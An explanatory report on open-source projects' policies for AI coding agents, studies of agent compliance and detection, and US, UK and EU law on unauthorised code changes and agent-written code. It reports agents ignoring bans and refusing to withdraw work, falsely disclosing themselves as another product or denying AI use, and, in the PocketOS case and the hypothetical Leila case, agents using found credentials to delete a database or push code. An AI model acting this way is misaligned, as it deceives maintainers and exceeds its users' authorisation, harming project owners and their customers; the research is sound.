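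One project's rules can also contradict another's. RustPython requires each commit message to include a line beginning "Assisted-by" and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that many agents add. Apache Kafka accepts "Co-authored-by". The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove any line that credits an AI as co-author and to take full ownership of the code. An agent that signs its work the same way everywhere may therefore break some projects' rules.

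*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found the same disagreement in the instruction files that projects write for agents. Of the repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibited crediting an AI, and fewer required it. For pull request descriptions, more repositories required disclosure (5.8%) than prohibited it (1.9%).

### Why the studies' figures differ

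Researchers have counted projects' policies on agent-written contributions several times in 2026. Hora and Robbes examined the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories that met their activity criteria and found 118 policies, of which 60 required disclosure and 88 required a person to oversee the contribution. With Zacchiroli, they then extended the search to 2,000 repositories and added 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies they found, 137 required disclosure and 122 made the human contributor accountable.

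Robles and German combined the first 118 policies with a list compiled by volunteers. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) started from 800 popular repositories and followed links to other projects' policies.

| Study | Policies or projects | Against AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | 118 | 26 (22%) discourage or forbid it |
| Hora and colleagues | 281 | 42 (15%) forbid it |
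| Robles and German | 209 | 42 (20%) prohibit it |
| Yang and colleagues | 67 | 14 (21%) mainly prohibit it |

Part of the difference comes from how the projects were sampled. The volunteers built their list around the debate over AI contributions, and 36% of the projects on it banned AI. Projects whose owners feel strongly about the issue are more likely to appear on a list like that.

The counts also depend on how each study defines its categories. Hora and Robbes put Mastodon, a social network, in their "discouraged" group because its developers "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, which is weaker than the outright prohibitions counted in the larger study. Yang and colleagues sorted projects by their main approach, so a project that generally accepts AI could still ban it for some purposes. Of the 40 projects in their largest group, which accept AI under conditions,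 43% also excluded some kinds of AI contribution.

Hora and colleagues see no early sign of a move towards restriction, noting that the share of permissive policies rose from 78% in the first study to 83% in the second. The sample and the categories both changed between the studies, so the rise doesn't show that any owner relaxed its rules.

All these percentages also leave out projects with no policy. The larger study found a policy in only 245 of the 2,000 popular repositories, or about 12%. It searched only certain files for certain words, so it would have missed a rule announced on a blog. Even so, an outsider who picks a popular project at random will probably find no written rule about AI. The researchers also warn against applying their results to closed-source projects.

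Of the 42 projects in Robles and German's study that banned AI, 34 cited the burden on maintainers, 33 the quality of the code and 24 uncertainty over copyright. Eight objected on ethical grounds, such as the energy AI uses or the working conditions of people who label its training data. Some owners who worry about quality might accept AI contributions if agents wrote better code, but that would not resolve the ethical objections.

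### An experiment with four agents

A rule can influence an agent only if the agent or its operator knows about it. Yang, He and Zhou tested this in July 2026 in a second study, *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*. They chose 106 simple faults that 49 projects with AI rules had already fixed. For each fault, they gave an agent the fault report and a copy of the repository from before the fix, with the project's rules in place. The agent had to repair the fault and prepare a pull request, but nothing went to the real project.

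Each task tested one of four rules: do not contribute AI-written code, disclose the use of AI, run the required checks, or leave a certain step to a person. The four agents were OpenCode running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Each agent completed 280 runs. In 106 of them, it received the repository unchanged. In the rest, the researchers edited the instruction file that the agent reads when it starts, adding either a one-sentence reminder to follow the AI policy or the rule itself. If an agent broke the rule in an unchanged repository, it then got one message that named the rule and asked it to correct its work.

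In the table below, the first figure is the share of runs that complied in the unchanged repository. The second also includes runs that the agent corrected after the message.

| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not contribute | 0%, then 13% | 0%, then 7% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 23% |
| Disclose AI use | 23%, then 81% | 17%, then 55% | 40%, then 96% | 37%, then 97% |
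| Run the required checks | 54%, then 97% | 4%, then 100% | 92%, then 100% | 42%, then 90% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0%, then 33% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |

The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of the 347 runs where their starting instructions didn't already include it. Of the 248 violations in those runs, 242 happened without the agent ever opening the file. GPT-5.5 often ran the required checks because it does so by habit.

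Most projects keep their AI rules in contribution guides, which agents seldom read. Hora and colleagues found policies in 228 contribution guides but in only 34 of the instruction files written for agents. Zarzycki found such instruction files in only 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

Agents disclosed their involvement more often when the researchers quoted the rule in the starting instructions. Three of the four agents then did so in 60% to 77% of runs. Quoting the rule made little difference to whether agents ran the checks, although Yang and colleagues say in their summary that reminders improved both disclosure and checking.

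Quoting a project's ban on AI contributions led to only three refusals in 116 valid runs, all by GPT-5.5. The same model kept its contribution all 30 times the researchers told it about the ban and asked it to withdraw. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents will follow an instruction that adds a step to their work, but resist one that undoes the work. They suggest this may be because training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping.

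Some of the disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as "Claude" or "Claude Code", which are another company's products. In other runs, an agent ticked a box in the pull request form to confirm that no AI had been used. The paper does not report how often either happened. Both are worse for a maintainer than a missing disclosure, because a false answer gives the maintainer no reason to ask.

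The program that runs an agent could easily prevent wrong model names by filling in the name itself, since it already has that information.

The result for bans may overstate violations, because the researchers counted a prepared pull request as a contribution, when the operator might still read the rules and decide not to send it. Preparing a fix privately would not break OpenJDK's ban, for example. The agents' response to the correction message is stronger evidence, because by then they had been told about the ban and asked to withdraw.

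The samples are also small. Most figures in the table come from about 25 to 30 runs, and the figures for leaving a step to a person come from only 9 or 10. An agent that refused in none of 30 runs could have a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%. The tasks were simple, and because nobody reviewed the pull requests, the experiment doesn't show how agents behave once a maintainer replies.

The agents were also doing what their user had asked. If Pennywell banned AI-written code, Ines might not think to tell her agent to check for such rules before starting, because she has never contributed to software and may not know that contribution guides exist. Her agent probably wouldn't open the guide, so neither would learn of the ban until Tomas closed the pull request.

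### How often people disclose, and whether anyone can tell

Contributors don't disclose much AI use. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) searched pull requests from January to September 2026 for any mention of it. In eight established scientific Python projects, all of which ask contributors to disclose AI use, the median share of pull requests that mentioned it was 4.56%. In 11 quantum computing projects, only three of which ask for disclosure, the median was 0.43%.

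The true rate of AI use is probably much higher than the disclosed rate, which Li and colleagues treat as a minimum. In a separate survey of people who use quantum software, 715 of the 917 who answered the question said they used AI for quantum tasks. The two figures can't be compared directly, because most of those respondents may never have sent a pull request to these projects.

Asking contributors to disclose AI use may still help. Rahman and colleagues cite research that associates AI policies with more disclosure and longer review discussions. This is a correlation, and projects that adopt a policy may already have had more AI-written contributions to disclose.

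Contributors might not disclose AI help because they fear a harsher review. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found no such penalty in an experiment where a commit message disclosed AI help, although reviewers rated identical code lower when they believed a junior developer had written it. But the participants were used to AI at work, and the message presented AI as a tool that a person had used. Reviewers may be harsher on code from a stranger's agent. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes maintainers of Flask and pandas, two Python libraries, whose only stated reason for rejecting some pull requests was that they looked AI-generated. Most of the pull requests in that study were closed without comment.

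A ban on AI use gives contributors a reason to hide it, because the project will close a pull request if the contributor admits to using AI but may merge the same code if they say nothing.

Software can recognise some agents even when contributors don't disclose using them. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a program on 33,580 pull requests from five agents to identify which agent had written each one. The program scored 97.2% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. All the pull requests came from agents, so this doesn't show how well the program would distinguish an agent from a person.

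*AgenTag* (2026) added 6,618 pull requests by people and could distinguish them from agents' pull requests. It relied mainly on the wording of descriptions and commit messages, and the code helped little. A person might therefore avoid detection by rewriting the description of an agent's pull request, but the study did not test this. Some agents also leave few traces. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and concluded that surveys based on pull requests or instruction files miss a substantial share of AI activity.

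### Is good code enough?

If owners can't reliably tell who or what wrote a change, perhaps they should judge only the change. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a set of add-ons for the command line, come close to this view, writing that they are "not interested in policing tooling." Contributors to curl, a program for transferring data, must meet the same licensing and quality requirements whether or not they used AI.

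Useful fixes support this position. If Pennywell banned AI-written code, its customers would keep losing rows from their exports just because an AI wrote the fix. The maintainers who merged Kai Gritun's code evidently found it worth having. Robles and German add that a policy should not exclude people who could not contribute without AI, such as those who lack technical knowledge or don't write well in the project's language.

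The difficulty of detecting agent-written code is a good reason not to rely on a ban, but it is a weaker argument against having one than it seems. Project owners have other rules that are hard to check. For example, maintainers usually can't tell whether a contributor copied code from a former employer, but they still have good reason to forbid it.

Critics of this view point first to maintenance. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 repositories after it was merged. Agent-written code needed more corrections than human-written code and introduced more security weaknesses, although it did not consistently need more maintenance overall. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that agents failed more often at a second task when they were building on code written by an agent. Standard measures of code quality did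 not explain this well. The failures were more clearly linked to subtle changes the first agent had made to how the program behaved, which a reviewer could easily miss.

That makes it hard to judge the code alone, because a patch can look good in review and cause trouble later. But the second study didn't test whether people also find agent-written code harder to build on. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that studies of what happens after a merge get conflicting results, depending on choices such as how long researchers follow the code and which files they count. The results are also averages, which reveal little about a one-line fix. Xia and Miller found the largest maintenance burdens from agent-written code in projects that merged more code without review, which supports careful review more than a ban.

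The second objection is that somebody has to be accountable for the code. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer also sent a pull request to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's contributors then noticed that their AI policy was written as if a person were behind every contribution. Manita and Amari found the same gap in four of the six organisations they compared. The other two, matplotlib and LLVM, which makes tools for building software, had rules for agents acting alone. Manita proposed an amendment to SymPy's policy, but the project closed it without merging.

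Even projects that don't care which tools contributors use care about accountability. The next sentence in Oh My Zsh's statement is "We're interested in accountability." Only 3 of the 281 policies in Hora and colleagues' study allowed fully automated contributions. How much accountability matters depends on the change. Tomas can maintain Ines's corrected line without her help. If her agent had sent a new system for connecting to banks, he would need someone who could explain its design and repair it when a bank changed its rules.

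The third objection is that an owner decides what its product does and may refuse even code that works, as matplotlib's maintainers did. Docusaurus, Meta's software for building documentation websites, has received AI-generated pull requests of about a thousand lines that add features nobody asked for. Its maintainers now require contributors to get agreement before making significant changes.

This refutes the claim that an owner ought to merge good code, but it doesn't support a ban, because the owner is equally free to welcome agents. The case for judging a contribution by its code alone is strongest for small bug fixes, where everybody agrees on what the program should do and a test can check whether the fix works. Yet of the 209 projects Robles and German studied, only DuckDB, a database, had rules that explicitly treated bug fixes differently from new features.

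### What a written rule can do

Contributors who read a project's rules can avoid working on something the owner will refuse, and those who ignore the rules can't fairly complain when their pull request is closed. Maintainers also don't have to argue the same point with every contributor. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against poor AI contributions in the policies they studied, including 91 for closing pull requests and 39 for banning or blocking users. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label pull requests that seem fully automated and close them after three days unless a real person responds.

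Rules also help to establish whether the owner's approval was missing. Suppose Pennywell requires contributors to confirm that they have read and understood their code, and Ines's agent falsely ticks the box for her. Tomas then merges the fix on false information. Without the rule, he would not have been wrong about anything Pennywell had asked contributors to confirm.

If Pennywell bans AI-written code and Ines says that an agent wrote hers, Tomas may still merge it because it works. Pennywell has approved the merge only if Tomas had the authority to make an exception, so a careful policy would specify who can make one.

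But a rule in a contribution guide can't stop a merge, because GitHub doesn't check the guide before it lets Tomas merge. An attacker with a stolen credential has no reason to obey the guide, and the experiment suggests that an honest person's agent may never open it. Yang and colleagues therefore advise projects that want to enforce a ban to use a control outside the agent, such as an automatic test that blocks the merge or a required human review. The test would have to recognise that an agent wrote the code, but a required review would not, because it applies to every change.

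## What is the outside contributor liable for, and who owns the code?

An outsider who breaks a project's contribution rules usually risks no more than a closed pull request or a ban. Breaking computer-misuse law can lead to prison, but that law depends on whether the outsider had permission, what they knew and intended, and sometimes what harm they caused. Consider three invented outsiders who each use a coding agent to stop Pennywell's app from losing rows:

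- Ines sends her agent's fix as a pull request. Tomas means to close it, but he clicks the wrong button and merges it.
- Marek is a former Pennywell engineer whose old login still works. He uses it to put a good fix straight into the main branch.
- Leila tells her agent to send Pennywell a pull request. The agent finds a Pennywell password in an old log file and writes the fix into the main branch without asking her.

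### What the offences require

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking, and victims can also sue under it. Govinfo's *Title 18 § 1030* makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter.

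The Supreme Court read the offence of exceeding authorised access narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a number-plate database for money. This broke his department's rules, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database for his work. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the offence covers entering files that are off limits, but not using permitted files for an improper purpose. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put a file off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too.

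Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is an offence to make a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Altering a program counts as access. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer, program or data, or is reckless about doing so.

| Offence | Required state of mind | Required result | Maximum prison term for a first offence, if nobody is hurt |
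|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA: unauthorised access | Intends the access | Obtains information | One year, or five in some cases, such as acting for financial gain |
| CFAA: sending harmful code | Knowingly sends it and intends the damage | Damage | One year, or ten if it causes certain harms, such as losses of $5,000 |
| CFAA: unauthorised access that causes damage | Intends the access, but need not intend the damage | Damage and loss | One year, or five if the person was reckless and caused certain harms |
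| UK section 1 | Intends the access and knows it is unauthorised | None | Two years |
| UK section 3 | Knows the act is unauthorised, and intends impairment or is reckless about it | None | Ten years |

The UK Act can apply if either the accused or the computer was in the UK, so one fix could break the law in both countries.

### Ines: a proposal the owner invited

Ines did nothing that Pennywell had blocked. The code was public, Pennywell had left pull requests enabled, and Tomas merged hers. His mistake matters to Pennywell, but it doesn't make her pull request unauthorised access.

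An invitation to send pull requests has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court in England held that a company's consent to receiving email does not extend to messages meant to disrupt its system. A court could apply the same reasoning to a malicious pull request like the one an agent sent to myNetwork.

If Ines's fix has a bug that harms Pennywell's users, they are more likely to sue Pennywell than her. The CFAA expressly bars claims under it for negligently designed software. A user could still try an ordinary negligence claim against her, but she has no contract with the users, and Pennywell could have tested her code before releasing it.

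Ines would be in a weaker position if she had lied to Pennywell by saying she wrote and tested the code herself. The company might then sue her for misrepresentation, but it would have to show that it relied on her statement and lost money as a result. That would be difficult because Tomas merged the fix by accident. If her agent made the false statement without her knowledge, Pennywell would also find it hard to show that she intended to deceive anyone.

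### Marek: a login that still worked

Marek's position is much worse than Ines's, although his fix is better. The closest US precedent is the second appeal in *United States v. Nosal* (2016). David Nosal had left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry, and people working with him used a current employee's login to get into its computers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld his conviction (Harvard Law Review, *United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)*, 2017). The court held that "without authorization" means without permission. According to the law blog Trade Secrets Watch, the court also cited an earlier case in which both sides agreed that a former employee who used his old company login would have had no authorisation.

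Marek could argue that Korn/Ferry had withdrawn its permission, whereas Pennywell left his login active. But his permission came with his job, which he knew had ended, so a court would probably treat the working login as Pennywell's oversight.

He might also cite *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025), in which the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for two employees, one of whom had used the other's password. According to Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025), the court held that employees with legitimate access do not violate the CFAA by breaking workplace computer policies, unless there is evidence of "code-based hacking". NRA Group, the employer, argued in its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025) that this narrowed the statute too far. The ruling helps current employees more than Marek, but a court that looks only for technical barriers might be more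 receptive to his argument that his login still worked.

Marek could also argue that any information he obtained was already public. But the CFAA does not require the information to be secret, and his login may have shown him private discussions or settings.

Whether he caused damage is less clear. The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Marek would say he repaired the program. Pennywell could argue that unapproved changes, even good ones, impair the integrity of its code. The ordinary meaning of "impairment" favours Marek, unless his fix breaks something else.

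Even a good fix can lead to a lawsuit, because loss under the CFAA includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. Suppose two Pennywell engineers each spend three eight-hour days checking what else Marek changed, at a cost of $110 an hour. That comes to $5,280, just above the $5,000 of loss in one year that Pennywell would need to sue on this basis. Pennywell could then claim the cost of the investigation, even if it kept the fix.

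The UK case against Marek is simpler. He altered a program without Pennywell's consent and knew that he no longer worked there. A section 1 offence doesn't require damage. His best defence would be that he honestly believed he had permission, for example because Tomas had asked him to help. A section 3 offence is harder to prove because Marek meant to improve the app. But if he skipped the tests, knowing that his change might break the app, a prosecutor could argue that he was reckless.

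### Why good motives may not be a defence

Marek intended to use a login he had no right to use. His motive is separate from that intent, and may matter more to his sentence than to his guilt. Glenn Mangham, a British student, broke into Facebook's systems in 2011 and copied its source code. He said he had been looking for security flaws to report, but he still went to prison. The Court of Appeal halved his eight-month sentence in 2012.

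In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which includes accessing a computer solely to correct a security flaw. Marek could not easily rely on this policy, because losing a spreadsheet row is not a security flaw. He would have a better argument if he had been fixing a fault that exposed customers' bank details. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions* quotes the department's warning that claiming to do research is "not a free pass".

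The policy, section 9-48.000 of the Department of Justice's manual, also directs prosecutors not to bring charges that rest only on a breach of a contract or a website's terms. Breaking Pennywell's contribution rules alone should therefore not lead to a federal prosecution. But the policy is guidance for government lawyers and doesn't prevent Pennywell from suing.

The UK government has been planning a legal defence for security researchers. Computer Weekly reported in May 2026 that the government had included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in its National Security Bill. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, called the proposal "much narrower" than the protection researchers had hoped for, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform*. Even a broad defence for security research would probably not cover someone who repaired a spreadsheet export.

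### Leila: an agent that went further than she asked

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case similar to Leila's at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, an agent working on a test system there found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database, despite written safety rules. The agent was PocketOS's own, not an outsider's, but as in Leila's case, it found a credential and used it in a way nobody had requested.

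The leading US ruling on who is responsible for an agent's access is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to do so while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. The CFAA applies to persons, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

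By that reasoning, Leila accessed Pennywell's repository when her agent did. But a CFAA offence also requires that she intended the access. Comet's users had asked the assistant to go to Amazon, whereas Leila asked only for a pull request and did not know her agent had found a password. The ruling did not address an agent that disobeys its user.

The UK Act leaves a similar gap. Under section 3, causing an act counts as doing it, so Leila is not excused just because her agent carried out the command. But she is guilty only if she knew the act was unauthorised. So nobody may have committed a crime, even though a person who knowingly did the same thing would have.

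Leila's position would change if she had agreed to her agent's request to use the password, or if she found out afterwards and let the agent continue. In an earlier case against Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could withdraw the company's access even though users had shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that continuing after Facebook's written demand to stop was unauthorised access. If Pennywell sent Leila a similar written demand and she ran the agent on its repository again, she would find it much harder to deny knowledge.

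The agent's vendor might also be responsible, depending on how the product works. A coding agent that runs commands on Leila's laptop resembles Comet. If the agent instead runs on the vendor's servers and contacts GitHub from there, the vendor has a weaker claim that only the user accessed GitHub. Commentary from the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a different design could lead to a different result, and the court did limit its decision to the facts before it.

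### Paying for an agent's mistakes

Pennywell could sue Leila without relying on the CFAA by arguing that she was negligent in giving her agent too much freedom or failing to watch it. The court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* expressly left such claims open and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Leila isn't automatically liable, because she could still argue that she took reasonable care, or that Pennywell contributed to the problem by leaving a password in a log file.

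GitHub's terms of service make users responsible for activity under their accounts, including accounts they set up for automated programs. This would cover what Ines's agent did through her account. The terms are less useful against Leila because her agent used Pennywell's credential. Users accept these terms in an agreement with GitHub, so the terms don't automatically give Pennywell a claim.

Regulators may take a similar view of agents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, objected in September 2026 to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and argued that people should answer for what they tell a tool to do. Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court ruling supports those remarks. Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed an AI escaped human control, records later showed that it had followed instructions. Leila's case would be different, because her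 agent did something she had not asked for.

In an earlier case, Ferguson had also argued that a provider should be liable for a customer's misuse of its product only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law with it. If courts adopted both views, Pennywell would more often have to seek its money from an individual like Leila than from a large AI company.

### What a contributor promises

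Computer-misuse law covers how the code got in, but Pennywell also needs the right to use it, because copyright normally belongs to the person who wrote the code or their employer. A contributor can give this permission without separate paperwork. Under GitHub's terms, anyone who adds content to a repository that displays a licence offers it under that licence and confirms that they have the right to do so.

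If Pennywell's repository carries the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, Ines's pull request comes with the same permission. If the repository has no licence, Pennywell would have to argue that she gave permission by offering the fix.

Some owners also require a contributor licence agreement (CLA), a contract that grants the owner specific rights. The Apache Software Foundation's agreement for individuals includes copyright and patent licences. Contributors state that each contribution is their own original work or mark it as someone else's. They provide their contributions without a warranty, which would help Ines if a bug she introduced by mistake caused trouble.

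Other projects use the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which the Linux kernel's developers introduced in 2004. The contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each commit. This certifies at least one of the following:

- They created the contribution, wholly or partly, and have the right to submit it.
- It is based on earlier work, and as far as they know, that work's licence allows them to submit it.
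- Another person who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

None of these fits Ines well. She described the fault, but her agent wrote the whole fix. She does not know what earlier code the agent's model drew on, and the agent cannot certify anything because it is not a person. The developers of QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, banned AI-generated code in 2025 largely because they did not see how contributors could honestly sign the certificate for such code.

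The Linux kernel's developers, by contrast, accept AI-assisted code, but a person must review it, add the sign-off and take responsibility. Agents may not add the sign-off themselves. Under this rule, a sign-off from Ines would mean that she had checked the code and accepted responsibility for submitting it. It would not prove that she wrote the code or that the agent had copied nothing.

An agent has no legal standing to make such a promise itself, as Manita and Amari point out. If Ines's agent accepts a CLA for her, whether she is bound depends on whether its action counts as hers. The US E-SIGN Act allows software to form a contract if its action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Ines would probably be bound if she had told the agent to accept the project's terms. It would be much harder to bind kody-w, who says he never asked his agent to send anything to Gas Town.

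Signing for a patch and understanding it are also separate requirements. Manita and Amari found that the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation give detailed guidance on licensing but do not require human oversight in their AI policies. SymPy and matplotlib require human oversight but do not give detailed licensing guidance. A contributor could therefore satisfy Apache's guidance without understanding a patch, or explain a patch to matplotlib's maintainers without knowing where the agent got the code.

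### Who owns code that an agent wrote?

In the United States, perhaps nobody owns the copyright in code written by an agent. The US Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on AI-generated works that copyright protects only human authorship. A person can hold copyright in parts they wrote, in creative changes they made to the AI's output, or in the way they selected and arranged it. The Office found that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to count as the author.

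In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a copyrighted work must have a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register an image and named his AI system as its only author. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. The case did not decide how much a person must contribute when they work with an AI. The Office's report on that question is influential but does not bind the courts.

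Copyright probably wouldn't cover Ines's fix even if she had typed it herself, because it corrects one line and there are few ways to write it. Authorship matters more for a larger contribution, such as 300 lines that connect the app to a new bank. If an engineer designed the structure and rewrote much of the agent's code, copyright may cover some of it. If Ines just asked the agent for a connection to her bank and sent the result, copyright probably covers none of it under the Office's approach.

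The answer could be different under UK law. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. Ines might be that person. The government has consulted on removing this protection, and lawyers disagree about how the protection fits with the requirement that a work be original.

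### What the company holds after the merge

A merge does not transfer copyright to Pennywell. Under US law, its rights depend on where the code came from.

| Origin of the code | May Pennywell use it? | Can Pennywell stop others copying it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Pennywell employee wrote it at work | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider wrote it and granted an ordinary licence | Yes, on the licence's terms | Generally not without the outsider, who keeps the copyright |
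| An agent produced it without enough human authorship | Yes, unless it copies someone else's work | Not through copyright |
| An agent reproduced someone else's protected code | Only if that code's licence allows it | Not through a copyright of its own |

Code without copyright can still be useful to Pennywell, and the company keeps its rights in the parts its employees wrote. The lack of copyright matters more if agents wrote most of the product and a competitor copies those parts. Pennywell could try to protect private code as a trade secret, but not code it has published. To register its copyright, it would also need to know which parts an agent wrote, because the Copyright Office requires applicants to exclude AI-generated material that is more than trivial.

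Labelling code when it is contributed makes this easier. The Apache Software Foundation has recommended a "Generated-by" label since 2023. OpenInfra, which supports open-source software for running data centres, adopted the label and made it mandatory, according to Manita and Amari.

Pennywell does not automatically own code that Marek writes after leaving, and if he wrote the fix during his new job, his new employer might own it. Leila's agent bypassed the pull request, so it is doubtful that she licensed anything to Pennywell. Whether she did may not matter if copyright doesn't protect the fix, but it would matter for a large change that she had partly written.

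Copied code is a bigger risk to Pennywell than code nobody owns. In the US, a company can infringe copyright without knowing that it copied anything, so Tomas's good faith would not be a complete defence. The GPL, an open-source licence, requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to offer its source code on the same terms. If the 300 lines for the bank connection closely match a GPL program, Pennywell might have to publish more of its own code or remove those lines. It could also owe damages for the versions it had already released.

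It is less clear when the AI's vendor is also liable. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot's use of open-source code. A US judge dismissed one of their main copyright-related claims in 2024 because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies, and they appealed. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in answer to simple prompts. That case was not about code, and a German ruling does not bind US courts.

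If Ines had signed a CLA stating that the code was her original creation, Pennywell might be able to sue her for breaking that promise. But she is unlikely to have enough money to cover a large copyright claim, and Pennywell would still have to replace the code.

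## What does the company owe its customers, regulators and auditors?

A customer who loses money or data because of an unauthorised change will usually claim against Pennywell, since the outsider may be hard to find and unable to pay. The fact that Pennywell never approved the change helps if it sues the outsider, but it is a weaker defence against customers and regulators, because their claims mostly depend on what the company released and how well it protected its systems.

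### Defective software in the EU

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software. It makes manufacturers liable for harm their defective products cause, even if nobody at the company was careless. Pennywell is the manufacturer of its whole app, including the line that Ines's agent wrote.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A change is therefore not a defect just because it was unapproved, and Marek's good fix makes the app no less safe. A dangerous change would make the app defective even if Tomas and three colleagues had approved it.

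Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. If a change makes the app erase five years of a customer's household accounts and she pays a specialist €400 to recover them, she can claim the €400. If Pennywell instead restores the accounts from a backup at no cost to her, she probably has no loss to claim for.

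If the change instead copies her accounts to a stranger, the EU directive doesn't help her. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, distinguish destroyed data from leaked data and leave leaks to data protection law.

Pennywell can't avoid this liability through its terms of service. A court can also order it to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its approval and release records. If Pennywell doesn't comply, the court must presume the app was defective unless Pennywell proves otherwise.

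### Whether the company put the change on the market

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect arose after it put the product on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to a modification by someone else. Pennywell can update every copy of its app, so it can't argue that the app was safe when the customer installed it and became dangerous only with version 4.2.

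The company's consent matters more when an outsider made the change. Leila's agent used a stray password to add a fix to Pennywell's main branch without the company's consent. But if Pennywell's own build pipeline packaged the fix and sent it to customers, the company would find it hard to deny that it had supplied the update.

A manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that it did not put the product on the market. Under the directive's recitals, this covers a product that left the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will because of someone else's actions. The attack on Cline, in which someone used a stolen token to publish a version, resembles that situation. Amazon would have a weaker argument about its Q extension, because its own release process included the hacker's text in the product. Both incidents happened before the directive applied, and no court has ruled on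 a similar case.

A customer could answer that the older, genuine version of the app was already defective because it installed an attacker's update. Under the directive, a cybersecurity weakness can be a defect, and an outsider's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. The company might reply that a stolen credential is a weakness in its internal systems, not in the app. It is unclear which side would win.

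Proving that Tomas missed the problem would not help Pennywell. The directive excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, which is a much higher standard than showing that one reviewer missed it.

### Open-source components

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If Pennywell builds a volunteer's free spreadsheet library into its paid app and the library destroys customers' data, Pennywell is liable and the volunteer is not. Publishing the app's code would not exempt Pennywell, because it supplies the app commercially.

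If Pennywell buys the library from another company, the customer can claim the full amount from either of them. If Pennywell pays, it could try to recover the money from the supplier, unless the supplier is a small business and Pennywell has agreed by contract not to.

An outsider's agent could therefore affect Pennywell's liability without contacting Pennywell. It could send faulty code to a volunteer project, the project's maintainers might merge it, and Pennywell might include the new version automatically.

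### When the new liability rules start

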